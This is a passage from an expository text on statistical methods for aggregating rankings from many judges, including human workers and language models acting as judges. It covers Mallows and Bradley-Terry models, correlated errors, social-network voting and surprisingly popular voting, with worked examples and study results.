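A third reason is that the weights are themselves estimates. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, works out the cost for a related problem, in which several language models rate the same N texts on a numerical scale. Accuracy here is the squared correlation between the combined score and the texts' true quality. A plain average falls short of the best possible accuracy by a fixed amount Δ, because it ignores the differences between judges. A weighted score falls short by about κ/N, where κ depends on how hard the judges' parameters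 are to estimate. Weighting therefore helps only if

N > κ/Δ.

If κ were 2 and Δ were 0.02, for example, weighting would need more than 100 texts to help. If the judges were more alike and Δ were only 0.002, it would need more than 1,000. Ahn's proof concerns ratings, but the same trade-off should apply to rankings. Each of the students' quiz questions had only about ten items.

### Language models as judges

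Developers often use language models to compare other models' answers, because human comparisons are slow and expensive. These judges vary in quality, and there is usually no answer key. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply the Bradley-Terry model that Raman and Joachims used for student graders. The items are now the models that wrote the answers, and a judge's discrimination is written γ instead of η. A judge with a larger γ tells the items apart more reliably.

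Xu and colleagues chose 20 language models of very different sizes as judges. Each judge saw a question with two anonymous answers and picked one or declared a tie. The baseline was the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which gives every judge the same γ. The main comparisons used three sets of data:

| Data | Stand-in for the truth | Equal γ | Separate γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, 5 models | Published benchmark scores | Same order | Same order |
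| Chatbot Arena, 20 models | Ranking from human votes | 0.970 | 0.996 |
| New data, 45 models, 8 mixed judges | The separate-γ model fitted to all the data | 0.832 | 0.921 |

The numbers are Spearman correlations, which compare items' places in two rankings and equal 1 when the rankings are identical. The most informative test is Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers from two models. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.970 means that the squared differences in place add up to 40, and 0.996 means that they add up to 6, as they would if three pairs of neighbours swapped places. Separate γs therefore removed most of a disagreement that was already small. They also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu and colleagues count as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the runner-up scored 0.725, each with a margin of error of about 0.21, so the two were effectively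 tied.

The gain on the new data looks larger but is weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues combined six judges they considered poor with two they considered good. The reference ranking came from their own model, fitted to the complete data, so the comparison probably favours that model over the baseline. In another test, they fitted each method to random subsets of the data and compared the results with the same method's fit to the full data. This measures how quickly a method's results stabilise as data are added, but stable results can still be wrong.

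We should expect the ordinary model to rank this well. Suppose one judge has γ = 2 and another guesses. For two items one unit apart, the judges pick the better one 88 and 50 percent of the time, or 69 percent on average. For items three units apart, the average is 75 percent. A model with a single γ converts these averages into differences of 0.80 and 1.09, so a difference three times as large looks only 1.4 times as large. This distorts the values, but the better item still wins more often. If every judge compares every pair equally often, the ordinary model ranks the items by their number of wins, and with enough data that order will be correct.

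The distortion matters more for statements about uncertainty. In simulations where the judges differed in γ, the ordinary model's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true values less and less often as the data grew, because they narrowed around distorted estimates. The intervals from the model with separate γs contained the true values about 95 percent of the time. On the Chatbot Arena data, Xu and colleagues also report that separate γs made the intervals 5 percent narrower, but the two models' scores are on different scales. The scores range over 1.31 units with separate γs and 1.93 with equal ones, so the intervals became wider relative to the range of scores.

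Like σ in the student experiments, γ has no natural unit. Xu and colleagues set the geometric mean of the judges' γs to 1, so adding a very poor judge to the panel raises everyone else's. Only the ratios between γs are meaningful, and even these can change with the material. Kimi K2 Thinking had about 20 times the γ of Llama 4 Scout on MT-Bench, but less than three times on UltraFeedback, another collection of questions and answers. Most of the judges' estimates were more stable. Xu and colleagues caution that γ measures discrimination relative to the model's learned ranking, not objective correctness.

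### Reliability compared with human scores

The other 2026 study, *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compares the judges' estimated reliability with human scores. It used eight small open models as judges, the largest with about nine billion parameters. It recorded the probability that each judge assigned to each answer being better, rather than just the judge's choice, and averaged over both answer orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. Its model, BT-σ, divides the difference in quality by a separate σ for each judge.

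Human scores stood in for the truth on three benchmarks. SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each, and NovelEval has questions with passages to rank by relevance. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the human scores:

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of winning | 0.452 | 0.546 | 0.436 |
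| Bradley-Terry with choices | 0.473 | 0.573 | 0.434 |
| Bradley-Terry with probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| Best single judge, Gemma 2 9B | 0.504 | 0.637 | 0.453 |

Most of the improvement over simple averaging came from the Bradley-Terry model itself on two of the three benchmarks. Giving each judge its own σ added between 0.011 and 0.016. On SummEval, BT-σ also beat Crowd-BT, which scored 0.484. Crowd-BT is an older method that treats each judge as a mixture of a skilled judge and a random one. BT-σ even did slightly better than a version of the Bradley-Terry model that used the human scores to calibrate each judge's probabilities. The NovelEval result uses only seven of the 21 questions, because Qian and colleagues left out those where the judges' rankings were almost unrelated to the human ones.

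The last row shows the better of the two Bradley-Terry fits for Gemma 2 9B on each benchmark. This single judge matched the weighted panel on SummEval and beat it on Topical-Chat. Unlike the students' group orders, the panel's ranking was therefore not clearly better than its best member's. Someone without human scores would first have to identify that member, which the estimated σ is supposed to make possible.

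Qian and colleagues tested this by comparing 1/σ with how well each judge's own rankings matched the human ones. The correlation was 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat. These results are encouraging but imprecise, since with eight judges a correlation of 0.72 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.03 to 0.95. 1/σ correlated more strongly, at 0.90 and 0.93, with how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle, so the estimates followed the judges' consistency more closely than their accuracy.

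Using probabilities instead of choices also makes σ depend on how confident a judge sounds. Suppose two judges compare items one unit apart. Both always favour the better item, but the first gives it a probability of 73 percent and the second 55 percent. BT-σ would assign them σ values of about 1 and 5, although their choices are identical. The inferred accuracy can therefore be too low for a cautious judge and too high for a confident one.

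## Do real judges make the kinds of mistakes the models assume?

A model can rank judges correctly by accuracy and still describe their mistakes badly. When the true order of the items is known, we can check whether judges often make the mistakes the model treats as common.

### Checking the fit

The most complete test compares how often each possible ranking occurs with how often the model predicts it. Marden gives the statistic

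G = 2 × Σ observed × ln(observed/expected),

where the sum runs over all the rankings that occurred. With four items and a known true order, there are 24 possible rankings, and a G above 33.9 would count against the Mallows model at the 5 percent level. With ten items there are 3,628,800 possible rankings, so almost every count is zero and the test is useless. For longer lists, one has to compare coarser features of the data.

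One such feature is the distance from the true order. Maximum likelihood chooses φ to match the average distance, so a poor fit can show up in the spread of distances but not in their average. Suppose a judge ranks many sets of four items, paying full attention half the time and guessing the other half. The average is 1.5 wrong pairs, which gives φ = 0.46. A Mallows judge with this φ would produce a perfect list 23 percent of the time and a list with four or more wrong pairs 7 percent of the time. The figures for the half-attentive judge are 52 and 19 percent. The two-peaked distances for the Ten Commandments came from a similar mixture, but across different people rather than within one judge.

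The other feature is the error rate for each pair of items, which in the Mallows model depends only on how many places apart the items are. Neighbours should therefore be equally hard to order all the way down the list.

Judges who get different pairs wrong can receive the same φ. Two imaginary judges, Ruth and Omar, both rank sets of six items whose true order is A to F. Ruth always puts A, B and C in the first three places in the right order, then guesses the order of D, E and F. Omar always puts D, E and F in the last three places in the right order, but guesses the order of A, B and C. Each gets 1.5 of the 15 pairs wrong on average, so both receive a φ of 0.26.

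| Neighbours | Ruth right | Omar right | Mallows prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| B and C | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| C and D | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| D and E | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| E and F | 50% | 100% | 80% |

The model predicts that Ruth and Omar will each put the best item first 74 percent of the time. Ruth always does, and Omar does a third of the time. The number of pairs they put in the wrong order can't be used to tell them apart, because it has the same distribution for both: each judge's mistakes come from guessing the order of three items.

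### Puzzles and dots

*Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting* (Mao, Procaccia and Chen, 2013) tested the models on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The two tasks were to rank four sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them, and to rank four pictures by the number of dots in them, with too many dots to count easily.

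Both tasks had a known true order and four levels of difficulty. The puzzles in a set were always three moves apart, starting at 5 moves in the easiest sets and 11 in the hardest. The picture with the fewest dots always had 200, and each of the others had 3, 5, 7 or 9 more than the one before, depending on the difficulty. Each level had 40 sets, and each set was ranked about 20 times, for about 3,200 rankings per task. Workers earned ten cents per ranking and took a short quiz on the instructions first. The items started in random positions in a square so that a careless worker couldn't leave them in a suggested order.

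Mao and colleagues drew panels of ten workers and combined each panel's rankings by five methods: plurality, the Borda count, the Kemeny ranking, a fitted Thurstone model, and maximin, which sorts items by their worst head-to-head result. They also simulated panels of ten judges with Mallows or Thurstone noise.

| Aim | Simulated judges | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best item | Plurality was consistently worst | The Borda count was among the worst, and plurality never was |
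| Find the whole order | Plurality and maximin did poorly, and the Borda count was usually best | Plurality and maximin did poorly, with no clear winner among the rest |

The models therefore predicted the weaknesses of plurality and maximin for whole orders, but were a poor guide to finding the best item. Mao and colleagues found this less surprising for the puzzles than for the dots, because workers put very different amounts of effort into the puzzles. Most compared them in their heads, but some built a physical copy, and a few wrote a program to solve them. For the dots, everyone seems to have just looked at the pictures, so the researchers had expected the workers to be much more alike.

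A voting rule's performance is only indirect evidence about individual mistakes, because a rule could also fail when many workers misjudge the same puzzle. In *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013) used the same data to look at the pairs themselves. They found that a random-utility model with Gaussian noise matched the observed pair rates better than the Mallows and Plackett-Luce models did.

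For the puzzles, accuracy on neighbouring pairs fell from the top of the list to the bottom at every level of difficulty. It is easier to tell a 7-move puzzle from a 10-move one than a 13-move puzzle from a 16-move one. For the dots, accuracy was about the same throughout the list at the easier levels, as the Mallows model assumes. At the hardest level, where neighbours differed by only three dots, accuracy dropped in the middle of the list, and workers were surer about the pictures with the fewest and most dots.

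The puzzle results may explain why plurality held up. If people judge the top of the list best, their first choices are the most reliable part of their rankings, and the Borda count adds less reliable comparisons. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Borda count also did badly on the dots, where the top was no easier to judge than the rest at most levels.

### A separate parameter for each stage

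The generalized Mallows model, which Michael Fligner and Joseph Verducci published in 1986, allows a judge to be sharp at the top of the list and vague below. Meilă, Phadnis and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus ranking under the exponential model*, describe it by splitting the Kendall distance into n − 1 parts. For the item in place j of the true order, V_j is the number of items that belong below it but that the judge puts above it. Each part has its own dispersion:

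P(ranking) = φ₁^V₁ × φ₂^V₂ × … × φ_(n−1)^V_(n−1) / Z.

If all the φ_j are equal, this is the ordinary Mallows model. Z is still a product of factors, one for each stage, and the V_j are independent. When the true order is known, one can therefore estimate each φ_j from the average of its own V_j alone.

The ranking B, D, E, C, A has six wrong pairs if the true order is alphabetical. Four items are wrongly above A and two are wrongly above C, so the parts for A, B, C and D are 4, 0, 2 and 0. Marden describes another version, in which the stages are the judge's successive picks. The judge skips one better item by picking B first, then two by picking D, two by picking E and one by picking C, so the parts are 1, 2, 2 and 1. Both versions add up to six, but "stage 1" means placing the best item in the first version and choosing a favourite in the second, so readers have to check which version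 a study uses.

Ruth and Omar now look quite different:

| Stage | Ruth's φ_j | Omar's φ_j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The model fits Ruth's rankings exactly but Omar's only roughly. With φ₁ = 0.53, it gives A a 13 percent chance of falling to fourth place or lower, which never happens in Omar's rankings. A model that builds the list from the bottom up would fit Omar's rankings exactly and Ruth's only roughly.

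The main drawback of the generalized model is that it needs more data. For ten items, each judge has nine parameters instead of one, and a single list provides one observation for each. If an ordinary Mallows judge with φ = 0.5 ranked one list, nearly five of the nine stages would contain no mistakes on average, and φ_j would be estimated as 0 for each of them. Zhu and colleagues call the generalized model "in many cases too flexible". *Optimal Learning of Mallows Block Model* (2019) proposes a compromise, the Mallows Block Model, in which groups of stages share a parameter. Two groups, one for the top three stages and one for the rest, would be enough to tell Ruth from Omar.

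The true order is also harder to estimate when each stage has its own φ_j. With a single φ, the Kemeny ranking is the most probable order whatever φ is, but with a φ_j for each stage, the best order and the parameters depend on each other. Meilă and colleagues search for both together, building the order from the top one item at a time and abandoning any beginning that can't lead to the best answer. The search is fast when the judges mostly agree, but in the worst case it has to go through all n! orders. Fligner and Verducci suggested a shortcut, which is to sort the items by average place, try every order one swap away, and keep the most probable.

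### A separate noise level for each item

Some mistakes depend on the item being judged rather than on its position in the list. Suppose two rivers are almost equally long, but one is famous and the other obscure. A random-utility model could give both a value of 1, with a Gaussian σ of 0.5 for the famous river and 3 for the obscure one. A judge will then put each ahead of the other half the time. But against a third river with a value of 0 and a σ of 0.5, the famous one will come out ahead 92 percent of the time and the obscure one only 63 percent.

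No random-utility model with the same noise distribution for every item can reproduce this. If two items are equally likely to beat each other, such a model must give them the same value, and so the same chance against any third item. Changing the shape of the noise wouldn't help, and Marden conjectures that all reasonable shapes give nearly the same choice probabilities in these models.

The clearest evidence for unequal noise comes from people's taste in sushi. Mao and colleagues fitted three models to 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds. The Mallows and Plackett-Luce models both missed many of the observed pair rates, while a Gaussian model with a separate σ for each kind came close to all of them. Tuna roll had the smallest σ, and sea urchin had the largest because people tend to love or hate it. The estimated σ values were much more alike for the puzzles and dots. Unequal noise may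 therefore matter less when people look at similar items than when they recall facts about rivers of varying fame, though these data aren't enough to establish this.

Giving each item its own σ adds roughly one parameter per item. Because all the judges share these parameters, a larger panel doesn't need more of them, but they also can't represent one judge who knows South American rivers and another who knows Asian ones.

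The extra parameters also make fitting less dependable. Azari Soufiani and colleagues note that their guarantee of finding the best fit holds only when the variances are fixed in advance. Their flexible model beat Plackett-Luce on most measures with 50 sushi rankings, but the result was unclear on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily. On that criterion, the flexible model was better by an average of 6 points, with a standard deviation of 13.

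### Adding scores

Scores can show whether adjacent items in a ranking are nearly tied or far apart, which the ranking alone can't. The Mallows-Binomial model, which Michael Pearce and Elena Erosheva introduced in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, uses both scores and rankings. Each item has a quality p between 0 and 1, with lower values better. A judge's score for the item follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The judge's ranking follows a Mallows model centred on the order of the items from lowest p to highest.

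Pearce and Erosheva applied the model to a grant panel that the American Institute of Biological Sciences held in 2020. Nine judges discussed 18 proposals, scored them openly from 1.0 (best) to 5.0, and then privately ranked their top six. Two judges gave no ranking, and one ranked only five proposals.

The judges' rankings often contradicted their own scores. Leaving out ties, the seven judges ranked 2, 4, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 22 pairs in the opposite order from their scores. Some may have changed their minds during the discussion, since they ranked only after it ended.

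Scores were most useful for the lower-placed proposals. Five of the 18 appeared in nobody's top six, so the rankings alone couldn't separate them. Proposals 7 and 14 had expected scores of 1.61 and 1.68, and the next best had 2.09. The model put these two in the top two places but left their order uncertain. If the institute had money for six proposals, Pearce and Erosheva would fund four outright and choose the last two from three close contenders.

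The estimated θ was 0.53, or φ = 0.59, with a 90 percent interval for φ from 0.33 to 0.66. One judge clearly doesn't fit the model. This judge's top six included three proposals the whole panel placed 13th, 14th and 17th. Even if the other three were the panel's top three in the right order, the list would have 29 wrong pairs. At φ = 0.59, the model predicts 8.6 on average, and 29 or more only about once in 1,000 rankings. If the panel's order stayed the same without this judge, the other six would have a φ of at most about 0.46. The shared φ therefore doesn't describe this judge or the other six well.

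Adding scores doesn't change the Mallows part of the model, which still assumes that a judge is as likely to swap two very different neighbours in the ranking as two nearly equal ones. The model also assumes that the errors in a judge's scores are unrelated to those in the judge's ranking. A judge who overrates a proposal when scoring it will probably overrate it when ranking it too, so the model may count one error as two independent pieces of evidence and understate the uncertainty. *On the validity of bootstrap uncertainty estimates in the Mallows-Binomial model* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2022) shows that resampling the judges gives valid intervals for each parameter if the model is correct and the panel is large, but seven rankings are too few to rely on that result.

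### When one number is enough

When the true order is known and all lists have the same length, the estimate of φ is the average number of wrongly ordered pairs, converted to another scale. It is a fair summary of that average even if the Mallows model describes the judge badly. But the chance of ranking the best item first, when calculated from φ, may be wrong because that calculation depends on the model. Counting how often the judge ranks the best item first avoids this dependence.

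A single number is also enough to compare two judges if one of them is at least as accurate as the other in every part of the list. If each is better in a different part, the choice depends on what the ranking is for. An employer who wants to hire the best candidate should ask Ruth, while one who wants to reject only the worst candidate should ask Omar.

Finding out which case applies takes many lists. If a judge orders a pair of neighbours correctly 80 percent of the time, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of 14 percentage points with eight lists and 6 with 50. With only a few lists per judge, the average number of wrong pairs may be the only useful estimate, and differences in accuracy between the top and bottom of the list will be mostly due to chance.

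## What happens when judges share the same mistakes?

Without an answer key, we can measure only how close each judge is to the panel's shared view. This is the same as accuracy if the judges' errors are independent and centred on the true order, but not otherwise.

Suppose five judges rank four items whose true order is ABCD. Three submit CABD and two submit ABCD. Majorities of 3 to 2 put C ahead of A and B, and the judges agree on every other pair, so the Kemeny ranking is CABD. If we take it as the true order and estimate a separate φ for each judge, the three mistaken judges look infallible and the two correct ones look mediocre:

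| Measure | Judges who submitted CABD | Judges who submitted ABCD |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wrong pairs, out of 6 | 2 | 0 |
| φ estimated with the answer key | 0.62 | 0 |
| Distance from the fitted centre | 0 | 2 |
| φ estimated without the answer key | 0 | 0.62 |

A prior would make the estimates less extreme, but they would still favor the mistaken judges. Meir and colleagues' method, which uses each judge's average distance from the others, has the same problem. It estimates an error rate of 7 percent for the mistaken judges and 15 percent for the correct ones. The resulting weights raise the mistaken judges' share of the vote from 60 to 70 percent.

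The calculation goes wrong because it assumes the judges are independent. Four items can be ranked in five ways that put two pairs in the wrong order, and the Mallows model makes all five equally probable. Three independent judges who each got two pairs wrong would submit the same list only once in 25 times, so three identical lists would be strong evidence that the list is correct. But if the judges share a false belief, we should expect identical wrong lists.

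A better formula can't correct a bias that all the judges share if it uses only their lists. Suppose the lists follow a Mallows distribution around CABD. It could be that CABD is correct and the judges are unbiased, or that ABCD is correct and all the judges have the same bias. Every possible set of lists is equally probable under both explanations, so we need information from outside the rankings to decide between them.

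### Bias, copying and shared sources

Judges have a common bias if they all tend to make the same mistake, even without any contact. For example, people who have never met may all overestimate the lengths of famous rivers. Adding judges with the same bias makes the panel more likely to choose the wrong order. Suppose the correct order is ABCD, but 60 percent of potential judges believe it is CABD and the rest believe ABCD. A majority will be wrong 68 percent of the time on a panel of five and 98 percent of the time on a panel of 101. If only 40 percent held the false belief, increasing the panel from five to 101 would reduce the risk of a mistaken majority from 32 percent to 2 percent.

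Copying is different because the original opinion may be unbiased, but we count its random error several times. A shared source has a similar effect without any contact between the judges, as when several students use the same faulty atlas or several firms buy the same ranking software.

In both cases, the panel is effectively smaller than it looks. Suppose all the judges' errors have the same variance and any two judges' errors on an item have correlation ρ. The average of m judges' perceived values is then as precise as the average of

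m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many judges we add:

| Judges | Equivalent independent judges, ρ = 0.05 | Equivalent independent judges, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

If the judges' errors are correlated because they used the same atlas, adding judges who use other atlases will help much more than adding judges who use that one. Switching atlases won't remove a bias the judges already had.

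### Voters in a social network

Conitzer (2012), in *Should social network structure be taken into account in elections?*, argued that even if we know who talks to whom, the best rule ignores the network and gives each person one vote, rather than giving less weight to voters who influence one another.

In his model, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to a product with two factors for each voter. One factor, g, depends on the person's vote and on which answer is correct. The other, h, depends only on the person's vote and the neighbours' votes, so the h factors cancel out when we compare two possible answers, leaving only the g factors. If g is the same function for everyone, the majority answer is the most probable one.

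Suppose g is 0.6 for a correct vote and 0.4 for a wrong one, and two friends influence each other so strongly that they always agree. The odds that their joint vote is correct are 0.6² to 0.4², or 2.25 to 1, the same as for two independent voters who happen to agree. The model therefore describes friends who combine what each of them knows. A friend who only copied the other's vote would add no evidence, so their g would be the same for correct and wrong votes, and the copied vote should have no weight.

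Conitzer later wrote that one should take the 2012 conclusion "with a grain of salt", and proposed a model in which the network does matter. Each pair of neighbours has one conversation about two options, and each conversation favours the correct option with probability p, greater than one half. Every voter then votes for the option that most of their conversations favoured. Two neighbours' votes are related because both depend on the conversation between them.

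In his example, eight voters form two separate groups of four. Each talks to everyone else in their group, and all eight vote for option a. Another eight sit in a ring, where each talks to both neighbours and the person opposite, and all eight vote for b. The vote is tied, and every voter talks to three others. If p is 0.6, these votes are about 1 percent more probable when a is correct, but if p is 0.9, they are about 9 percent more probable when b is correct.

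This happens because one set of eight voters must all be wrong, which requires at least eight of their twelve conversations to favour the wrong option. Exactly eight such conversations can make all the voters wrong in nine ways in the two groups of four, compared with seven in the ring. When p is high, these cases account for most of the probability of a unanimous mistake, so the voters in the groups of four are more likely to be wrong. No ranking of voters by their position in the network would work for every p.

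Calculating the probability of the votes in this model is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting problems that have no known efficient method. Conitzer shows that a computer can efficiently find the most probable combination of correct answer and conversation results, but the answer in that combination may differ from the one that makes the votes most probable.

### Rules for an unknown network

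Usually we don't know the network. In *Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (2015), Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka extended the conversation model to rankings and asked which voting rules still find the true order as the number of voters grows. In their model, each conversation produces an estimate of every item's value, with independent Gaussian errors. Each voter ranks the items by a weighted average of the estimates from their own conversations.

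If the noise is the same for every item, several rules find the true order on any network: the Borda count, choosing the most common list, and every rule that follows the pairwise majorities when they contain no cycle. Plurality can fail. The proof requires that voters with many contacts don't rely too heavily on any one conversation, which is true if they weight all their conversations equally. Voters with few contacts have votes related to only a few others, while voters with many contacts average so many independent conversations that they are almost always right, even though their votes may be related to many others.

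If some items are noisier than others, the Borda count and the most common list can fail too, but the rules that follow pairwise majorities still work. Suppose the obscure river (σ = 3) in the earlier example is slightly longer than the famous one (σ = 0.5), with a value of 1.1 instead of 1. Voters who each have one conversation put the obscure river ahead of the famous one 51 percent of the time, so with enough voters the majority will be right about that pair. But they put the obscure river ahead of the third, much shorter river only 64 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the famous one. The famous river therefore gets an average of 1.41 Borda points and the obscure one 1.15, so the Borda count ranks them in the wrong order.

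These guarantees depend on each conversation having its own unbiased error. Procaccia and colleagues give a case where this assumption fails. Each voter starts with an opinion, and then everyone else adopts the original opinion of one central person. If that opinion was wrong, all the copied votes are wrong, and any reasonable rule that ignores voters' identities will give the wrong answer, no matter how many people vote. Someone who knew the network could instead use the central person's final vote, which draws on many other people's opinions.

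### Asking judges to predict other answers

Surprisingly popular voting asks judges for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then chooses the answer that is more common than the judges predicted. Dražen Prelec and colleagues introduced the method in 2017. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, to which a majority often wrongly says yes.

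Suppose 60 percent of people say yes and expect 90 percent to agree. The other 40 percent know the answer is no and that the mistake is common, so they predict that 60 percent will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 percent. Since only 60 percent say yes, "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is more popular, so the method chooses "no".

With the same numbers, if the three judges who rank C above A predict that 90 percent of people will do so, and the two correct judges predict 60 percent, the method puts A above C. But the two correct judges may not realise that their view is unusual. If they predict that only 10 percent of people will rank C above A, the average prediction is 58 percent. The actual share is 60 percent, which is higher than predicted, so the method chooses the wrong order. With these numbers, the method works only if the correct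 judges predict that more than 15 percent of people will make the mistake. If all five judges ranked C above A, the method couldn't choose the correct order, because nobody would have voted for it.

Predicting the frequency of every ranking is impractical, since even four items have 24 possible orders. In the 2021 study, Hosseini and colleagues instead asked for a predicted favourite or a predicted ranking and applied the method to each pair of items separately. They tested it on 720 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who compared sets of four countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. The workers' votes and predictions were both about as inaccurate as guesses, but combining them produced significantly better orders than ordinary voting rules. The method still relied partly on known answers, because the researchers used 15 questions from an answer key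 to set the numbers that turn predicted rankings into probabilities.

For longer lists, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, asked 432 workers about sets of five items drawn from lists of 36. They applied the method to each set, then combined the sets into one ranking. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, report results for both groups of workers. The table shows the share of pairs in the wrong order within each set, averaged over three voting rules, when workers gave complete rankings for both questions:

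| Items in each set | Topic | Votes alone | Votes and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Countries | 32.5% | 14% |
| 4 | Films | 42.5% | 15.5% |
| 4 | Paintings | 55% | 22% |
| 5 | Countries | 43% | 8% |
| 5 | Films | 54% | 11.5% |
| 5 | Paintings | 45.5% | 4.5% |

The improvements are large, but this isn't a strong test of shared mistakes. Guessing would put about 50 percent of pairs in the wrong order, and an error rate of 55 percent over 20 sets of four is within the normal range for guessers. Most of the voters seem to have known little about the films and paintings, rather than shared a false belief about them.

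### Experts and non-experts with the same centre

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models*, worked out when the method succeeds if the judges fall into groups. Each group follows a Mallows model centred on the true order, but with its own φ. Collas and Irurozki (2020), in *Concentric mixtures of Mallows models for top-k rankings*, had studied such a model with two groups, experts and non-experts.

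With two groups, a share p of experts, no more than half, is enough if

(p/(1 − p))² ≥ 2 × Z(φ_N)³ × φ_E^(n(n−1)/2) / Z(φ_E)²,

where E stands for experts and N for non-experts. For five items and φ_N = 0.8, this requires 21 percent experts if φ_E is 0.3, and 42 percent if φ_E is 0.4. With an intermediate group I as well, one sufficient condition is

p/Z(φ_E) + (1 − p)/Z(φ_N) ≥ 2 × (φ_E p/Z(φ_E) + φ_N(1 − p)/Z(φ_I)).

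If φ is 0.1 for experts, 0.4 for intermediates and 0.8 for non-experts, at least 32 percent of the judges must be experts to meet the condition. Neither condition is necessary for the method to work, so it may also work with fewer experts.

When the three-group condition holds, the true order is at least twice as common among the votes as any other order. This is because the left side of the condition is at most the probability of a perfect list, and the right side is at least twice the probability of any particular wrong list. Choosing the most common list would therefore also find the true order.

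A model cannot represent a shared mistake if every group's centre is the true order. Even the non-experts order each pair correctly more often than not, so with enough votes the majorities will be right. Collas and Irurozki therefore treat finding the centre as an ordinary problem of combining rankings. The predictions can still reduce the number of votes needed, and in simulations with 1 percent experts, surprisingly popular voting needed fewer votes than Copeland's rule. To represent a shared false belief, the model would need at least one group with a different centre.

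Hosseini and colleagues fitted the model to the 432 workers' answers. An earlier fit with two groups had put the share of experts below 20 percent. The new fit had a large group between the experts and the non-experts, and they concluded that three groups described the workers better than two. But they fitted the groups to each worker's distance from the known true order, so they didn't show that one could identify the experts without an answer key.

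The third group also makes the estimates less reliable. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini and colleagues simulated votes from the fitted models and tried to recover the parameters. The estimate of φ for the experts' votes was off by 3 percent with two groups and by 80 percent with three. The error in the estimated share of experts rose from 2 percent to 37 percent.

### Separating consensus from disagreement

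Mistakes that only some judges share leave a visible pattern, because those judges differ from the rest in the same way. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, use such patterns to extend the Bradley-Terry model that Xu and colleagues applied to language models as judges. Judge k's score for item i is

γ_k μ_i + D_ki,

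where μ_i is the item's consensus score, γ_k is the judge's sensitivity to the consensus, and D_ki is the judge's disagreement about that item. D must consist of a few patterns that recur across judges and items.

In their example, three judges compare three answers to a programming question. A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. One judge is a coding expert and the other two are generalists:

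| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist's scores | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| Consensus μ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert's disagreement D | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Each generalist's disagreement D | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three judges have γ = 1, so a model that gives each judge only a sensitivity couldn't represent how they differ. The disagreement term shows that the expert prefers A. But the consensus still puts B first, and to prefer the expert's order, we would need to know which judge understands code. Yu and colleagues therefore describe γ as sensitivity to a shared signal "rather than global judge quality". Similarly, given enough comparisons from each of the five judges, the model could separate them into camps of three and two but couldn't show which camp was right.

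An error that all the judges share never appears in D. To separate the two terms, the model requires γ to average 1 across the judges and each item's disagreements to average zero. The consensus score μ_i is therefore the average of the judges' scores for item i. If every judge overrates B by the same amount, the whole error goes into μ. If a third generalist replaced the coding expert, the three rows of scores would be identical, and all three judges would prefer the answer with the bug.

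The model is useful when only part of the panel shares a bias. In one simulation, six of nine judges were reliable about mathematics and three about coding, and each judged almost at random outside their own subject. The model recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 35 for the sensitivity-only model and none for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

A harder test added a biased source that always favoured a fixed group of items and supplied about as many comparisons as the rest of the panel combined. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each method's rankings before and after the addition:

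| Data | With disagreement term | Sensitivity only | Ordinary Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | −0.27 | −0.26 |
| Xu and colleagues' data | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The disagreement term preserved much of the original ranking on UltraFeedback but little on Chatbot Arena or MT-Bench. On Xu and colleagues' data, all three methods partly reversed the original ranking. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that severe coordinated bias can affect the consensus.

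### Items with known answers

We can check for shared mistakes directly by including some items whose order we know. In the five-judge example, knowing that A belongs above C would be enough to show that the three judges who agree with the fitted centre are wrong about that pair.

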